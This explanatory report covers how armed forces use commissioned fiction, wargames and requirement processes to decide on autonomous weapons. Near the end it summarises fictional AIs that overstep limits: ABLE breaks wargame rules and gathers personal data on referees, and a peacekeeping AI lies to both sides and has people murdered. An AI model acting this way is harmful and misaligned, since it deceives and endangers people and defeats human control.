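# How militaries use fiction and wargaming to set requirements for autonomous weapons

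## What is a weapon requirement, and where do stories and wargames enter?

A requirement is an official statement of what a future weapon or force must be able to do. Armed forces use it to justify a purchase and to tell the supplier what to deliver. A big weapon can take ten years to develop and stay in service for decades, so whoever writes the requirement has to make many assumptions about future wars, such as who the enemy will be, what weapons it will have, and what will break first. Defence organisations get some of these assumptions from intelligence reports and recent wars. Their planning staffs invent others by writing descriptions of future situations, running wargames, and sometimes paying authors for short stories about future conflicts.

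Requirements come from operating concepts, which are official documents that set out how forces might fight in future. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces fight with what they have now. A story or a game can influence a concept, a requirement or doctrine.

People disagree about whether stories and wargames should shape weapon requirements. Defenders see them as a cheap way to discover a mistake before it kills people. Critics suspect that an organisation that buys weapons and also pays for depictions of future war will mostly get depictions full of weapons it wants to buy. The dispute is especially sharp for autonomous weapons, because people can use the same imagined war to argue for letting a machine choose its targets or for forbidding it.

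### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This definition closely follows the US directive on autonomy in weapons. Under this definition, a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person still picks what it attacks.

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone, is remotely piloted. A crew on the ground flies it over a satellite link, finds the target on video and fires. The Javelin anti-tank missile is partly autonomous. A soldier chooses a tank and locks the missile on to it, and after launch the missile steers itself to that tank. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, is autonomous. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar of a type stored in its memory, then dives on that radar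 without anyone approving the particular attack.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had shown that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. This makes requirements harder to interpret, because a drone that picks individual vehicles from a class its operator has approved may count as autonomous in one document and partly autonomous in another.

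### Stories, scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames

A scenario is a description of a future situation that serves as the setting for a plan, study, story or game. It usually includes a date, a map, hostile parties and a reason for the war, and it leaves open what happens next.

A story fills that in with characters and one course of events, and the author decides the outcome. Commissioned fiction is fiction that a defence organisation has paid for or requested to explore future conflict.

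In a tabletop exercise, officials or officers talk through a scenario with a guide, who introduces new developments and asks what each of them would do. Often there is no active opponent and no formal rule for deciding whether an action works.

A wargame is an exercise without real forces in which people make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences. Blue is the sponsor's side, and Red is the opponent's. Adjudicators decide what each move achieves, using dice, tables, a computer model or their own judgment.

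Stories and wargames differ most in who can make an idea fail. In a story only the author can make the new weapon fail, while in a wargame several clever people on the Red side spend two days trying to defeat it. That is a good reason to take a game more seriously than a story as a test of a plan. But when the weapon does not exist yet, somebody has to tell the adjudicators how well it works, and that figure may decide the outcome before Red has moved. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint centre for concepts, doctrine and experimentation, describes the wargame as a tool that "does not serve predictive purposes" and that allows a mostly qualitative analysis of what players did and what resulted.

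An experiment is a different thing again. There, troops or engineers try out real equipment, often prototypes, to see what it does.

### One imaginary drone, from scenario to doctrine

Suppose a navy's planning staff writes a scenario set in 2038. A hostile state has put mobile anti-ship missile launchers on a chain of islands and is jamming every radio link within 200 kilometres. The staff may have taken the idea from a story, or they may commission one afterwards because busy officers are more likely to read ten pages of fiction than a ninety-page annex.

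Concept writers then ask how the fleet could fight there. They propose sending cheap drones ahead of the ships to search for the launchers for hours without contact with home, and this becomes part of an operating concept. A tabletop exercise lets lawyers, pilots and supply officers look for flaws in the idea in an afternoon. A wargame tests it harder, because Red may scatter the launchers, set out decoys, or park the real ones beside a fishing harbour.

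Next, analysts compare the concept with existing forces and find a capability gap. The navy's present drones need a constant radio link, so none of them can do the job. The requirement defines in figures what would fill this gap. The new drone must search 400 square kilometres in six hours without a link, tell a launcher from a lorry nineteen times out of twenty, and attack the launcher. Budget officials then allocate money, say 40 million dollars for prototypes in the first year. Companies build the drone, engineers test it, and the navy buys it. Finally, doctrine writers specify who may launch it, over what terrain, and what the commander must know first. Wargames return at this stage, now with the drone as part of Blue's forces, and may reveal a new gap that restarts the process.

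Autonomy entered this chain because the scenario included jamming, which ruled out a remote pilot. Nobody explicitly decided to buy an autonomous weapon. If the staff had written that the communication links would be patchy but usable, a remotely piloted drone would have been good enough. The requirement might also have included a condition that a person confirm each attack, or that the drone stay away from buildings, if the scenario had placed a village next to the launchers. The staff can therefore make much of the decision in a paragraph of scene-setting that no budget official reads.

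Real purchases are less orderly than this. Sometimes a company offers a finished drone and a service writes the requirement to fit it, or officials decide they need a weapon after watching a war abroad.

### JCIDS, the system that ran for 22 years

From 2003, the United States used the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to turn capability gaps into requirements. A service that wanted a major weapon first wrote a document describing the gap, usually after a study that measured the existing force against an approved planning scenario. A later document gave the performance figures. Both went through the Joint Staff to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), which was made up of the services' second-ranking officers and chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The services needed the council to validate their requirements. It normally met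 once or twice a week, according to the Army War College's *Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC)*, and its task was to identify, assess, validate and prioritise what the joint force needed.

JCIDS was widely criticized. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, and Dan Patt found that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in the process. Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel, told the magazine that the vice chiefs had traded support for one another's requirements. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, made a similar complaint in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*, saying that the council's members "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". If these critics are right, JCIDS delayed autonomous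 weapons, as it did everything else, but seldom rejected them.

One senior service official, speaking anonymously to Breaking Defense, did defend the council's gate, calling it "an important one for rigor" because it let the joint force see what each service was building. The official gave the example of drones, which the Army was buying quickly. If it bought small ones for the Pacific, they would be of little use to commanders there, who have to operate over vast distances.

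### The order of August 2025 and what replaced JCIDS

On 20 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to shut down JCIDS. A version of the order dated 7 November is titled *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025). The department was by then calling itself the Department of War. The order's aims are to find and meet the most pressing needs faster, bring in industry earlier, and tie requirements more closely to money. The successor to JCIDS, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026.

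The new process centres on a ranked list of operational problems. The JROC names the hardest problems facing the joint force and ranks them afresh each year. It no longer approves the services' own requirements. The problems are called Key Operational Problems in the order and Joint Operational Problems in the new process. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, the official slide summary, defines such a problem as a challenge that prevents the force from achieving an objective, "based on doctrine, threat, or concept". The list draws on the National Defense Strategy and the Joint Warfighting Concept, the Pentagon's operating concept for all the services.

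A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, connects the list to the budget. In each budget cycle, it takes problems from the top of the list and considers which programmes to start, change or end. It also allocates money from a new fund, the Joint Acceleration Reserve, which the Pentagon's cost analysts set aside from the overall budget beginning with fiscal year 2027. The fund is meant for what officials call the valley of death, the period when a working prototype is abandoned because no service has budgeted for it.

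The new Mission Engineering and Integration Activity does the technical work. Mission engineering means working out which combination of systems, from any service or company, would complete a whole military task. The Activity gives companies a releasable description of each problem, organises experiments with their equipment and the services' own, and recommends to the board which results should receive money from the reserve.

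For the imaginary drone, the JROC might now rank "finding mobile launchers under jamming" fourth. The mission engineers would put the problem to industry, three companies would bring drones to a test range, and the board would fund the best one from the reserve before a service took over the programme. A long performance specification might come only after the drone had flown. In January 2026 the process also had faster tracks for urgent needs, with a first version in the field after one year for a war under way and two years for a war that commanders expected. These requests start from a problem a commander already has and leave little room for invention.

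### What the new process asks of wargames and experiments

Neither the order nor the slide summary contains the word "wargame", but both cover experiments at length. The Office of the Secretary of War wants "structured and iterative experimentation campaigns" on the ranked problems, and wants each service to reform its process so that experiments can come before requirements.

Wargames can still enter earlier, through the Joint Warfighting Concept and what the Pentagon calls Joint Force Design, both of which feed the ranking. The slides place Joint Force Design mainly seven to twenty-five years ahead. Nobody can experiment with the equipment of 2045, so staffs who want to test an idea at that range have to imagine it or play it out in a game. The mission engineers may also draw on outside analysis, which could include a think tank's wargame. On this reading, wargames help decide which problems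 rank highest, before experiments help decide which products get funded.

A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for repeated games at set points in force design, so that planners can trace errors from early games before these "embed too deeply" in requirements that later shape experiments and tests. The worry seems sound. If a game wrongly assumes that all radio links will fail, and the resulting problem statement asks for drones that work without links, every later experiment will compare only autonomous drones, with no remotely piloted drone to show that the assumption was wrong.

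### Whether influence moves to the services and industry

The order gives the services more formal authority. Each service now determines its own requirements, and the new board may alter or end a service's programme only by exception. Stephanie Barna, Alan Estevez and Scott Freling, who advise defence contractors, concluded in Inside Government Contracts that service-level decisions would carry more weight than ever, and the War on the Rocks commentary also describes a larger role for service leaders. How much this changes in practice is less clear. If Kendall and Gunzinger are right about JCIDS, the services mostly got their way under the old rules too, but it took longer. The regional commanders, who would have to fight the war, have also gained a little power to offset that of the services, because they may now write a requirement without finding a service to sponsor it.

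The Pentagon is also moving back towards central control of drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems in July 2026. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months after that the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort under Owen West, set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If either body comes to decide which drones the force needs, the services will lose, for drones, the control over requirements they gained in August 2025.

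Industry's gain is clearer. Companies now hear about a problem before anyone has settled on a solution, and they can bring hardware to the experiments that influence how the reserve is spent. Inside Government Contracts calls experimentation "the funding onramp" and advises firms to plan their research so that it ends in a demonstration for the mission engineers. Companies don't get a vote, since the JROC ranks the problems and officials decide on the money, and the order subjects the experiments to procurement law and federal ethics rules. Still, a firm with a working autonomous drone is in a strong position when officials are asking what works, while someone proposing to restrict such drones has no prototype to demonstrate.

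Gunzinger, who prefers the new system to the old one, pointed out that the order lacks a named role for the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the National Defense Strategy. That office was also behind the 2023 version of the directive on autonomy in weapons. The board's secretaries may invite other officials with relevant expertise, so policy staff could well attend, but the order does not require anyone to invite them.

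Britain and France divide the work differently. In Britain, the Navy, Army and Air Force commands write most requirements, and the defence ministry's procurement organisation buys equipment to meet them. In France, the armed forces staff states the military need, and a separate procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement, runs the programme with the staff. Parliament sets the spending path several years ahead in a military programming law.

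### Caution, capability demand and the strength of a trace

The output of a story or game can be capability demand, meaning a call for more autonomous weapons or for greater autonomy, sooner or in wider use. It can also be caution, meaning a call to forbid, limit, delay or set conditions on autonomy, for instance through human control, testing or limits on where a weapon may operate. One event can lead to both. If Blue's drones sink a ferry in a wargame, one player might write in the report that an operator must confirm every target at sea, which is caution. Another might write that the navy should pay for better recognition software so that the drones can keep attacking without human help, which is capability demand.

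People often say that a story or a game "led to" a weapon or a rule. The evidence for such claims falls into four levels of strength, listed below from weakest to strongest, each with an invented example.

1. A shared name or theme. A commissioned story of 2029 features a drone swarm called Starling, and in 2033 an army buys a swarm and calls it Starling. The author may have inspired the name. It is just as possible that both had watched the same birds.
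2. Participants' testimony. A retired admiral tells an interviewer that a wargame in 2030 changed her mind about uncrewed boats. She was there, which counts for something, but memory tidies things up, and hers may not have been the mind that mattered.
3. Citation in an official document. The navy's operating concept of 2031 lists the wargame among its sources. Somebody on the staff knew the game and thought it worth naming, perhaps to dress up a choice already made.
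4. A changed requirement or budget line. The draft from before the game asks for a drone that can search for two hours. The draft from after it asks for six, gives the game's result as the reason, and the next budget adds 15 million dollars.

Even the fourth is not proof, since a new intelligence report received in the same month may also explain the change. A weak public trace does not show that a game had no effect, because many wargames and requirements are secret, and officers have no standard way to record that a story changed their plans. The four strengths also apply to changes that add caution. If a wargame is the stated reason for requiring an operator to confirm each target, the trace is as strong as it would be for a requirement to add four hours of flight time.

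## How do militaries commission fiction, and what do the stories say about autonomous weapons?

Armed forces often turn to fiction when they have a forecast but suspect that nobody will read it. Canada's army published such a forecast for 2025, *Future Force*, in 2003. The Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts, which advised the head of the army on the capabilities it would need, produced the forecast. Karl Schroeder, a science fiction writer who worked with the directorate, told Liptak, in *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war*, that the army's scenarios were in huge reports that "weren't very useful in that form". Schroeder turned the ideas into a novella about a Canadian patrol caught in street fighting in an African city, which the army published as *Crisis in Zefra* (Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts, 2005).

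### From the sponsor's question to the briefing

A commission begins with a question from the sponsor, sometimes a very broad one. Task & Purpose's *The Future of Warfighting* reports that the British Army asked August Cole, an American novelist and former defence reporter, what the operating environment would look like in the 2030s. Cole answered with "Automated Valor", a 2018 story in which soldiers of a British Commonwealth Legion fight Chinese troops in Djibouti.

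Other sponsors give authors a forecast to work from. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which works on the alliance's long-term development, drew up a profile of the future from its foresight studies, its survey of technology trends and its work on long-term requirements. The company SciFutures brought together authors to write stories based on that profile for *Visions of Warfare* (Phillips and Cole, 2016). Starting from the sponsor's forecast saves time, but authors who do so will tend to repeat its errors.

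The US Marine Corps wanted service members to write the stories for its Science Fiction Futures workshop. Its call for volunteers, *Marine Corps Warfighting Lab Science Fiction Futures Workshop*, offered a day at Quantico, Virginia, on 3 February 2016 with the novelists Cole, Max Brooks and Charles Gannon. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported 72 applications for 18 places. The US Army's Mad Scientist team, which studies future warfare, ran an open contest instead. Its 2019 round drew 77 entries from inside and outside the defence department, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

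Professional authors usually do research before they draft. Cole and the political scientist P. W. Singer wrote eight stories for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of Britain's defence ministry. *Stories from the Future*, Dstl's page for the collection, mentions extensive research and interviews with experts. Schroeder's novella has footnotes for its gadgets. For example, the patrol carries a carton of "swarmbots" in its vehicle, and the footnote leads to a product page of the robot manufacturer iRobot.

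It is harder to find out how sponsors review the drafts. Dstl does not say on its page who approved the stories. In Norway, some of the comment was public. Cole wrote *Arctic Night*, about a possible conflict with Russia in Finnmark, for the Norwegian Army's 2040 project. The military site Stratagem then republished it and asked three officers to respond, one of whom discussed whether science fiction has any military use.

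Finally the sponsor publishes the story and tries to get people to argue about it. NATO printed questions after each story, and the Canadians added a discussion to each part of the novella. Useful Fiction, the firm that Singer and Cole founded, also sells workshops, narratives for wargames and briefings for executives. Sponsors tend to add a disclaimer. The Canadian Army told readers not to quote *Crisis in Zefra* as an authority on policy or doctrine, and Dstl warned readers not to treat its stories as a guide to the defence ministry's views. Disclaimers let authors write things a ministry would not endorse, and they let sponsors promote an idea without having to defend it.

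The Marine Corps has given the fullest description of how a story might lead to equipment. Marine Corps Times' *Marines study sci fi to plan for future battlefield needs* (2017) reports that Brigadier General Julian Alford, who commanded the Warfighting Laboratory, wanted every Marine Corps concept to open with a short story. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Kirchner of the laboratory's futures division said planners would then wargame the concept and send it back if it failed. If it passed, troops would try it in live experiments, which would eventually lead to new doctrine and a changed force.

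Alford and Kirchner were describing a plan, and neither named a requirement that a story had changed. Still, the people who commission these stories work close to those who write requirements. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Futures Assessment* gives the division the mission of generating ideas to inform "concepts, capabilities, and requirements". The general who signed the foreword to NATO's anthology was its deputy chief of staff for capability development, and the Canadian directorate belonged to the army's capability development branch. These ties make influence plausible, but they are weaker evidence than a citation in an official document.

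### The rules of FICINT

Singer and Cole call their method FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", after the abbreviations spies use for human and signals intelligence. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, they set out rules that separate it from ordinary science fiction. The story must take place in the real world, its characters must behave as real people would, and things must go wrong, which rules out plots where the plan works and the good guys win.

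Cole and Singer allow only technology that already exists or is in development. They exclude "vaporware", meaning products that have been announced but not built, and complain that many military wargames and programme plans are full of it. The story should be set no more than a generation or two ahead, because too much changes at once beyond that. Writers must do the research that a non-fiction book would need and show it, for instance in endnotes.

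Some sponsors ignore these rules. NATO freed its authors from having to be "realistic", although Cole co-edited the book. Dstl announced its second collection, *Creative Futures*, in February 2026 in *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology*. The collection extends to 2122, which is closer to magic than to forecasting by Cole and Singer's standard. Dstl goes that far ahead to help defence avoid strategic surprise. Tim Dafforn, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, argued that planners who prepare only for what seems likely today "will be blindsided tomorrow".

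Cole and Singer argue for presenting research through stories because a character can guide a reader who knows nothing about quantum computing or machine learning through a situation where these technologies matter. They also think that people act more on emotion than on understanding, and that people don't recommend slide decks to their friends. They cite the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worried that its 182-page report of 2020 would go unread and opened it with a short story about a congressional staffer after a cyberattack on Washington. Kirchner had younger readers in mind. A lance corporal who read the Marine stories might be a master sergeant fifteen years later, and would already have thought about the future they described.

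These are good reasons to expect people to finish a story and remember it, but they don't help anyone judge whether the story is right, because a vivid scene makes a poor forecast as memorable as a good one. Cole and Singer compare FICINT to blending vegetables into a child's fruit smoothie. A sceptic may reply that officials should know what information they are being given. The endnotes partly address this, for readers who check them.

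Because the ban on vaporware requires every weapon in a story to exist or be in development, authors will mostly write about weapons that companies and laboratories are already trying to sell. The swarmbot footnote is a small example. The authors also have commercial interests. Cole's biographical note in the FICINT article lists consulting work for SparkCognition, an AI company, and Useful Fiction tells prospective clients that their goals and audiences "determine the best narrative". Unlike a sales brochure, however, a story must show the product failing, because of the rule that things must go wrong.

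### Who sponsors the stories, and which programmes still run

France set up its own Red Team of science fiction writers in 2019. The main English-language programmes are these:

| Programme | Sponsor | Date | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crisis in Zefra* | Canadian Army | 2005 | Stimulate interest and debate on the army's future concepts | Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts |
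| Science Fiction Futures | US Marine Corps, with the Atlantic Council | 2016 | Improve the Marine Corps' understanding of the future | U.S. Marine Corps |
| *Visions of Warfare: 2036* | NATO Allied Command Transformation | 2016 | Show that fiction can advance thinking about the future | Phillips and Cole |
| Mad Scientist writing contest | US Army | 2019 | Gain insights into a war with a near-equal opponent in 2030 | Modern War Institute |
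| *Invisible Force* | Army Cyber Institute, with Arizona State University | By 2020 | Help leaders picture information warfare | Liptak |
| *Stories from Tomorrow* | Dstl | Copyright 2021, published 2023 | Spark discussion that might challenge established thought | Dstl |
| *Creative Futures* | Dstl, with Coventry University | Announced 2026 | Prompt fresh thinking about the next 100 years of defence | Dstl |

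The Army Cyber Institute partners with Arizona State's Threatcasting Lab. In threatcasting, participants imagine a future threat and then work backwards to what might prevent it. *Invisible Force*, a 71-page graphic novel, begins with a drought in 2030 and a war between two African countries, during which a disinformation campaign accuses American soldiers of infecting refugees with tainted vaccines. An earlier Army novella, *Silent Ruin*, is about electronic and cyber warfare against NATO. Neither story focuses mainly on weapons that choose their own targets.

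Useful Fiction's website wrongly describes *Stories from Tomorrow* as an anthology commissioned by the US Army. Dstl states on its own page that it commissioned the book, which carries Crown copyright and a British defence contract number. Singer's personal website, *Useful Fiction*, also credits stories from the collection to Dstl. Prices are harder to establish. Dstl publishes the contract number, 1000156167, but not the sum. Some authors receive nothing. Liptak, for example, reports receiving no fee for a story reprinted in the Atlantic Council's anthology *War Stories from the Future*.

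Dstl's programme was still active in 2026. The University of Oxford's notice for a talk by Allen Stroud, *Using science fiction methods futures planning and research*, describes the *Creative Futures* editor as currently running the project with the laboratory. Australia's Army Battle Lab also published a commissioned story in June 2026, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, has invited soldiers to submit more.

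Most of the older programmes produced one book or one event. NATO called its 2016 anthology a proof of concept, and another NATO body, the Defense College in Rome, later made a graphic novel, *NATO 2099*, from contributions by 35 authors. The Marine Corps went on to hold writing contests, and its university published *Destination Unknown*, a graphic novel written and drawn by Marines. But the futures division that ran the 2016 workshop has suspended its newsletter indefinitely, according to the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Notes from the Edge*. It is unclear whether the US Army will hold another Mad Scientist contest. Singer and Cole began using their method in a monthly Defense One column in February 2026, as GovExec announced in *Defense One Launches "Fictional Intelligence"* (2026).

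### When the enemy has the swarm

"Silent Skies", from *Stories from Tomorrow* (Singer and Cole, 2021), is written as a newspaper report dated 19 July 2040. The day before, thousands of drones attacked London's Soho for more than eight hours, killing 335 people. The first wave hid among the morning's delivery drones and dived into a crowd waiting for the prime minister. Later waves took off from five rooftops, where they had been unwittingly delivered by cargo drone.

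Nobody in the story knows who controls the swarm. No group has claimed the attack, and investigators think a machine probably wrote the drones' code. Singer and Cole don't say whether a person picked any of the targets. That seems unlikely with thousands of drones in the air, so the swarm is probably autonomous.

The defence also relies on automation. London's air traffic system classifies drones as harmless or dangerous without human help. An expert in the story suggests that it misclassified some of the attackers and then repeated the error with hundreds more. Another automatic system diverts traffic and locks the doors of buildings. The police credit it with saving thousands of lives, but some people die in crashes as driverless vehicles rush out of the area. One survivor gets into a coffee shop just before the security gates come down, and only then receives the alert.

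A planner would learn from this story to defend against drones. The prime minister wants more surveillance, a way for the authorities to take over any drone that leaves its expected path, and military control of London's drone traffic. A lecturer at King's College London objects that truly safe cities would lose the openness their economy depends on, and industry bodies oppose the plan. Nobody in the story proposes a treaty against such weapons or asks whether Britain should own them. The brief partly explains these omissions, since each story in the book had to explain a technology and the background note before this one is about drone detection.

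In "A Glimmer of Hope", from the same collection, a Royal Marine remembers a rout. The enemy's quantum computers have broken British encryption, the squad's own drone flies into the squad's robot, and swarms and robot submarines destroy much of the fleet. The message for a budget official is to invest in quantum technology before somebody else does. But Singer and Cole also have a sailor with binoculars and signal flags come to the rescue, which is an argument for keeping people who can work without the network.

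### When the sponsor's own weapons fail

In "Skyfall", the opening story of *Visions of Warfare*, NATO quadcopters called Patrollers guard a reservoir in Kyrgyzstan. They tell friend from foe, fly their routes and recharge without help. Two operators watch over them in case "hostile action" is needed, and the drones can carry that out too. The story doesn't make clear whether an operator must approve each attack.

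Uzbek insurgents cannot hack the protected military satellites that the Patroller drones depend on, so they crash thousands of civilian satellites into one another until the debris destroys the military ones. Without a signal, the drones circle uselessly above the water. Their engineer, Bernardo, has a laser beacon that could guide them home, but he was so sure of the design that he never charged it. He tells his commander that the enemy has jammed the beacon, and throws it into the reservoir.

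Planners could take opposite lessons from this. A cautious planner might insist on a tested backup before anybody relies on autonomous sentries, while another might demand drones that can navigate and fight without satellites. Phillips and Cole include questions for both readers. They ask about the limits of true autonomy and whether NATO's operating concepts reflect them. They also ask "when and where" NATO will begin regularly deploying lethal autonomous systems, which assumes that it will.

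The Australian story is more favorable to autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Gauntlet* (Silkstone, 2026) opens with a drone attack on Australian tanks in a fictional South-East Asian country. The automated guns of the infantry vehicles shoot down dozens of drones. A tank commander slaps a control called the "AI release", and the machine gun on the roof starts picking its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Nobody debates this, which is reasonable because the gun is shooting at small drones and the crew has only seconds to respond. The guns work well, but the infantry vehicles are running out of ammunition.

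The army's organisation fails the soldiers before the technology does. A platoon equipped with drones and ground robots reaches brigade headquarters, where an operations officer has never heard of it and assigns it to guard duty. "We're a new capability, and no one has worked out how we integrate," its lieutenant says. Later, according to The Cove's summary, jamming and drones cripple a supply convoy, and the platoon improvises and ends up playing a central part in defending a logistics base.

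The story's lesson is to buy the equipment and train people to use it, including when communications fail. In the foreword, Major General Ana Duncan, whose command trains Australian soldiers, hoped the story would make teams think about how they would integrate new technology, "well or poorly". The Cove's reviewer connects the story to the government's investment programme, in which uncrewed systems and defences against them will drive much of the army's growth. The government had planned that spending before the story came out, so the fiction prepares soldiers for the purchase but did not cause it.

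A story that Cole wrote for NATO's Innovation Hub gives a stronger reason for caution. In it, robot dogs malfunction in extreme heat and struggle to tell friend from foe, according to The Parliament's *Stranger than fiction*. An official who took that seriously would write a requirement for trials in hot climates before the robots are allowed near friendly troops.

### When a machine takes command

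In "The AI of Beresford Bridge", also by Singer and Cole, Major James Junod commands the Red side in a British Army wargame and hands the job to ABLE, an AI that began as creative software at a video game studio. ABLE is more a commander than a weapon, but it decides what its drones and soldiers attack. Under its command, the Red side badly beats the British Army's most advanced force. ABLE puts a corporal in charge of a weapons company for reasons it cannot explain, and she turns out to be brilliant. It also makes drones collide in mid-air so that the wreckage falls unpredictably on a command post whose air defences cannot track it.

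Afterwards Junod's mentor, Brigadier Telley, objects that ABLE broke the rules of the exercise and perhaps the laws of war, sacrificed part of its own force, and collected personal data on everyone involved, including the referees and Telley's wife. "Our way of warfare is not algorithmic anarchy," he says, and he wants more testing before anyone acts on the result. Junod answers that Britain's enemies have far fewer rules and probably watched the whole game through hacked networks.

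This is the fullest argument about autonomy in any of these stories, and Telley makes good points. But Singer and Cole have weighted it against Telley. Their preface recalls the real exercise at Beresford Bridge in 1934, whose lessons about tanks British generals ignored and, by their account, the German army used for the Blitzkrieg. Anyone who has read the preface will expect Telley to be proved wrong. A careful planner could still use Telley's list to write requirements that keep such a system within the law and away from private data, but the easier lesson to draw is that Britain should adopt creative military AI before an enemy does.

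"Automated Valor" also puts a machine in charge of soldiers. A reviewer in the U.S. Naval Institute's *After Action Review* asked whether troops would follow, or die for, a computer program's decision.

*Creative Futures* includes a bleaker story by Stroud. According to the games news site Geek Native, it features an AI assigned to calm a conflict between two nations. The AI lies to both sides and has selected people on each side murdered, calculating that everyone will become too frightened to keep fighting. More accurate weapons would help it do this, so a planner who wanted to prevent it would have to restrict the means the AI may use and decide who can stop it.

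## What did France's science-fiction program cost, and what did it change?

France's Red Team Défense was a group of science fiction authors and artists who imagined future threats for the defence ministry from 2019 to 2023. It cost 5.83 million euros, and its successor, RADAR, cost 2.61 million. The figures come from a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, on the ministry's foresight work from 2017 to 2024. The auditors found it difficult to measure what either programme had achieved, according to *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, a summary of their report by the French military affairs website Theatrum Belli. The ministry's innovation agency, which ran the Red Team, has described how officials used the stories, but in its accounts of the programme for 2023 and 2024 it does not credit them with changing any weapon, requirement or rule.

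### Writers, soldiers and scientists

The ministry launched the Red Team in the summer of 2019 under the Agence de l'innovation de défense, then about a year old. The agency steered the work with the ministry's armed forces staff, procurement agency (DGA), and directorate for international relations and strategy (DGRIS). From the start, this involved both the officials who state France's military needs and those who buy weapons to meet them.

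After negotiating with several bidders, the ministry chose Université PSL, a university in Paris, to pick and coordinate the teams of authors. Université PSL's *Red Team Defense* names eight people who created the first season. They include the crime novelist DOA, the sociologist Virginie Tournay, the space opera authors Laurent Genefort and Romain Lucazeau, and the comic book artist François Schuiten.

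The writers invented the threats, and scientists and military experts helped develop them into scenarios. In wargames, Red is a side that tries to win, but the French Red Team imagined what an enemy or a disaster might do to France without playing against anyone. The agency wanted the worst scenarios that could threaten France and its interests between 2030 and 2060, and it said in the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024* that it gave the writers "almost total" freedom. It also described the experiment as a first in Europe. That claim is generous, since August Cole had written "Automated Valor" for the British Army by 2018, although the French went further by keeping a team together for several years.

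According to Université PSL, part of the work is strictly confidential. The public has been able to read synopses and three books, published under the title *Ces guerres qui nous attendent* ("The wars that await us"). The secrecy makes sense, because a scenario that exploits a real French weakness is also useful to an enemy, but it means outsiders can judge only the stories that the ministry chose to release.

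### From 2060 back to 2030

According to a record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the team first imagined the world of 2060. It then returned to the military capabilities expected in 2030 and asked which studies and projects the ministry might launch to avoid a strategic surprise and respond to the imagined threats.

Suppose the writers imagine an enemy who hides drones in shipping containers for ten years and activates them all on the same morning. The experts would work out what this attack depends on, such as batteries that hold a charge for a decade and software that recognises targets without a radio link, and which of these might exist by 2030. The ministry could then pay for a study of how to find dormant drones in a port, though that study would still be several steps away from a requirement.

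This is nearly the opposite of Singer and Cole's method, which limits writers to technology that exists or is in development. Looking ahead to 2060 frees writers from what companies sell today, but it also removes a check, because almost any weapon is conceivable forty years from now. Most of the program's usefulness therefore depends on the second stage, which the public synopses don't cover.

The team first presented its work online at the ministry's innovation forum in December 2020, in a demonstration known as season zero. It presented its first full season in July 2021. Season two dealt with an energy shortage and the manipulation of living things. Season three, shown in the summer of 2023, dealt with a war over resources in space and an army with brain implants. The agency counts three seasons and eight scenarios. Elsewhere the ministry counts four seasons, probably because it includes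 season zero.

Judging by their published summaries, none of the six scenarios from the Red Team's three full seasons is mainly about autonomous weapons. The writers had a military sponsor and were free to choose their subjects, and they mostly chose others, including virtual communities and bioterrorism. This weakens the Red Team as evidence that fiction drives demand for autonomous weapons.

### Missiles and fortresses in "The Sublime Porte Reopens"

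They came closest in season one, with "The Sublime Porte Reopens", whose title refers to an old European name for the Ottoman government. In Université PSL's synopsis, a nationalist junta takes power in Troy and threatens its neighbours, the Ionians and the Thracians. The neighbours rearm with help from Carthage, which pays for a chain of defences along Europe's eastern border. Troy stood in what is now Turkey, a NATO member, so the ancient names probably let the ministry publish a story about fighting an ally.

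In the story, hypervelocity missiles have changed how wars are fought. The Ministry of Armed Forces' *Reference Document Guiding Defence Innovation* (2023) uses the term for weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Defenders can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but a manoeuvring one is much harder to predict. All sides respond by linking sensors and defensive weapons into networks, known by the end of the 2040s as hyperfortresses.

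The hyperfortresses work, and the war reaches a stalemate. In 2043 one Trojan attack damages a Carthaginian ship, but the Ionians and Thracians achieve nothing when they strike back. The two sides try cyberattacks, sabotage and spies. Finally a crude nuclear weapon explodes in the atmosphere, and Carthage enters the war to support its allies. The synopsis leaves open who set off the bomb.

It also leaves open whether a person approves each shot that a hyperfortress fires. The speed of the missiles makes this doubtful. At five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level, a missile detected 100 kilometres away arrives in about a minute. An operator might confirm one interception in that time, but hardly thirty. A hyperfortress facing a large attack would almost certainly have to be an autonomous weapon system, so the setting implies autonomy, as it does for the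 imaginary navy drone.

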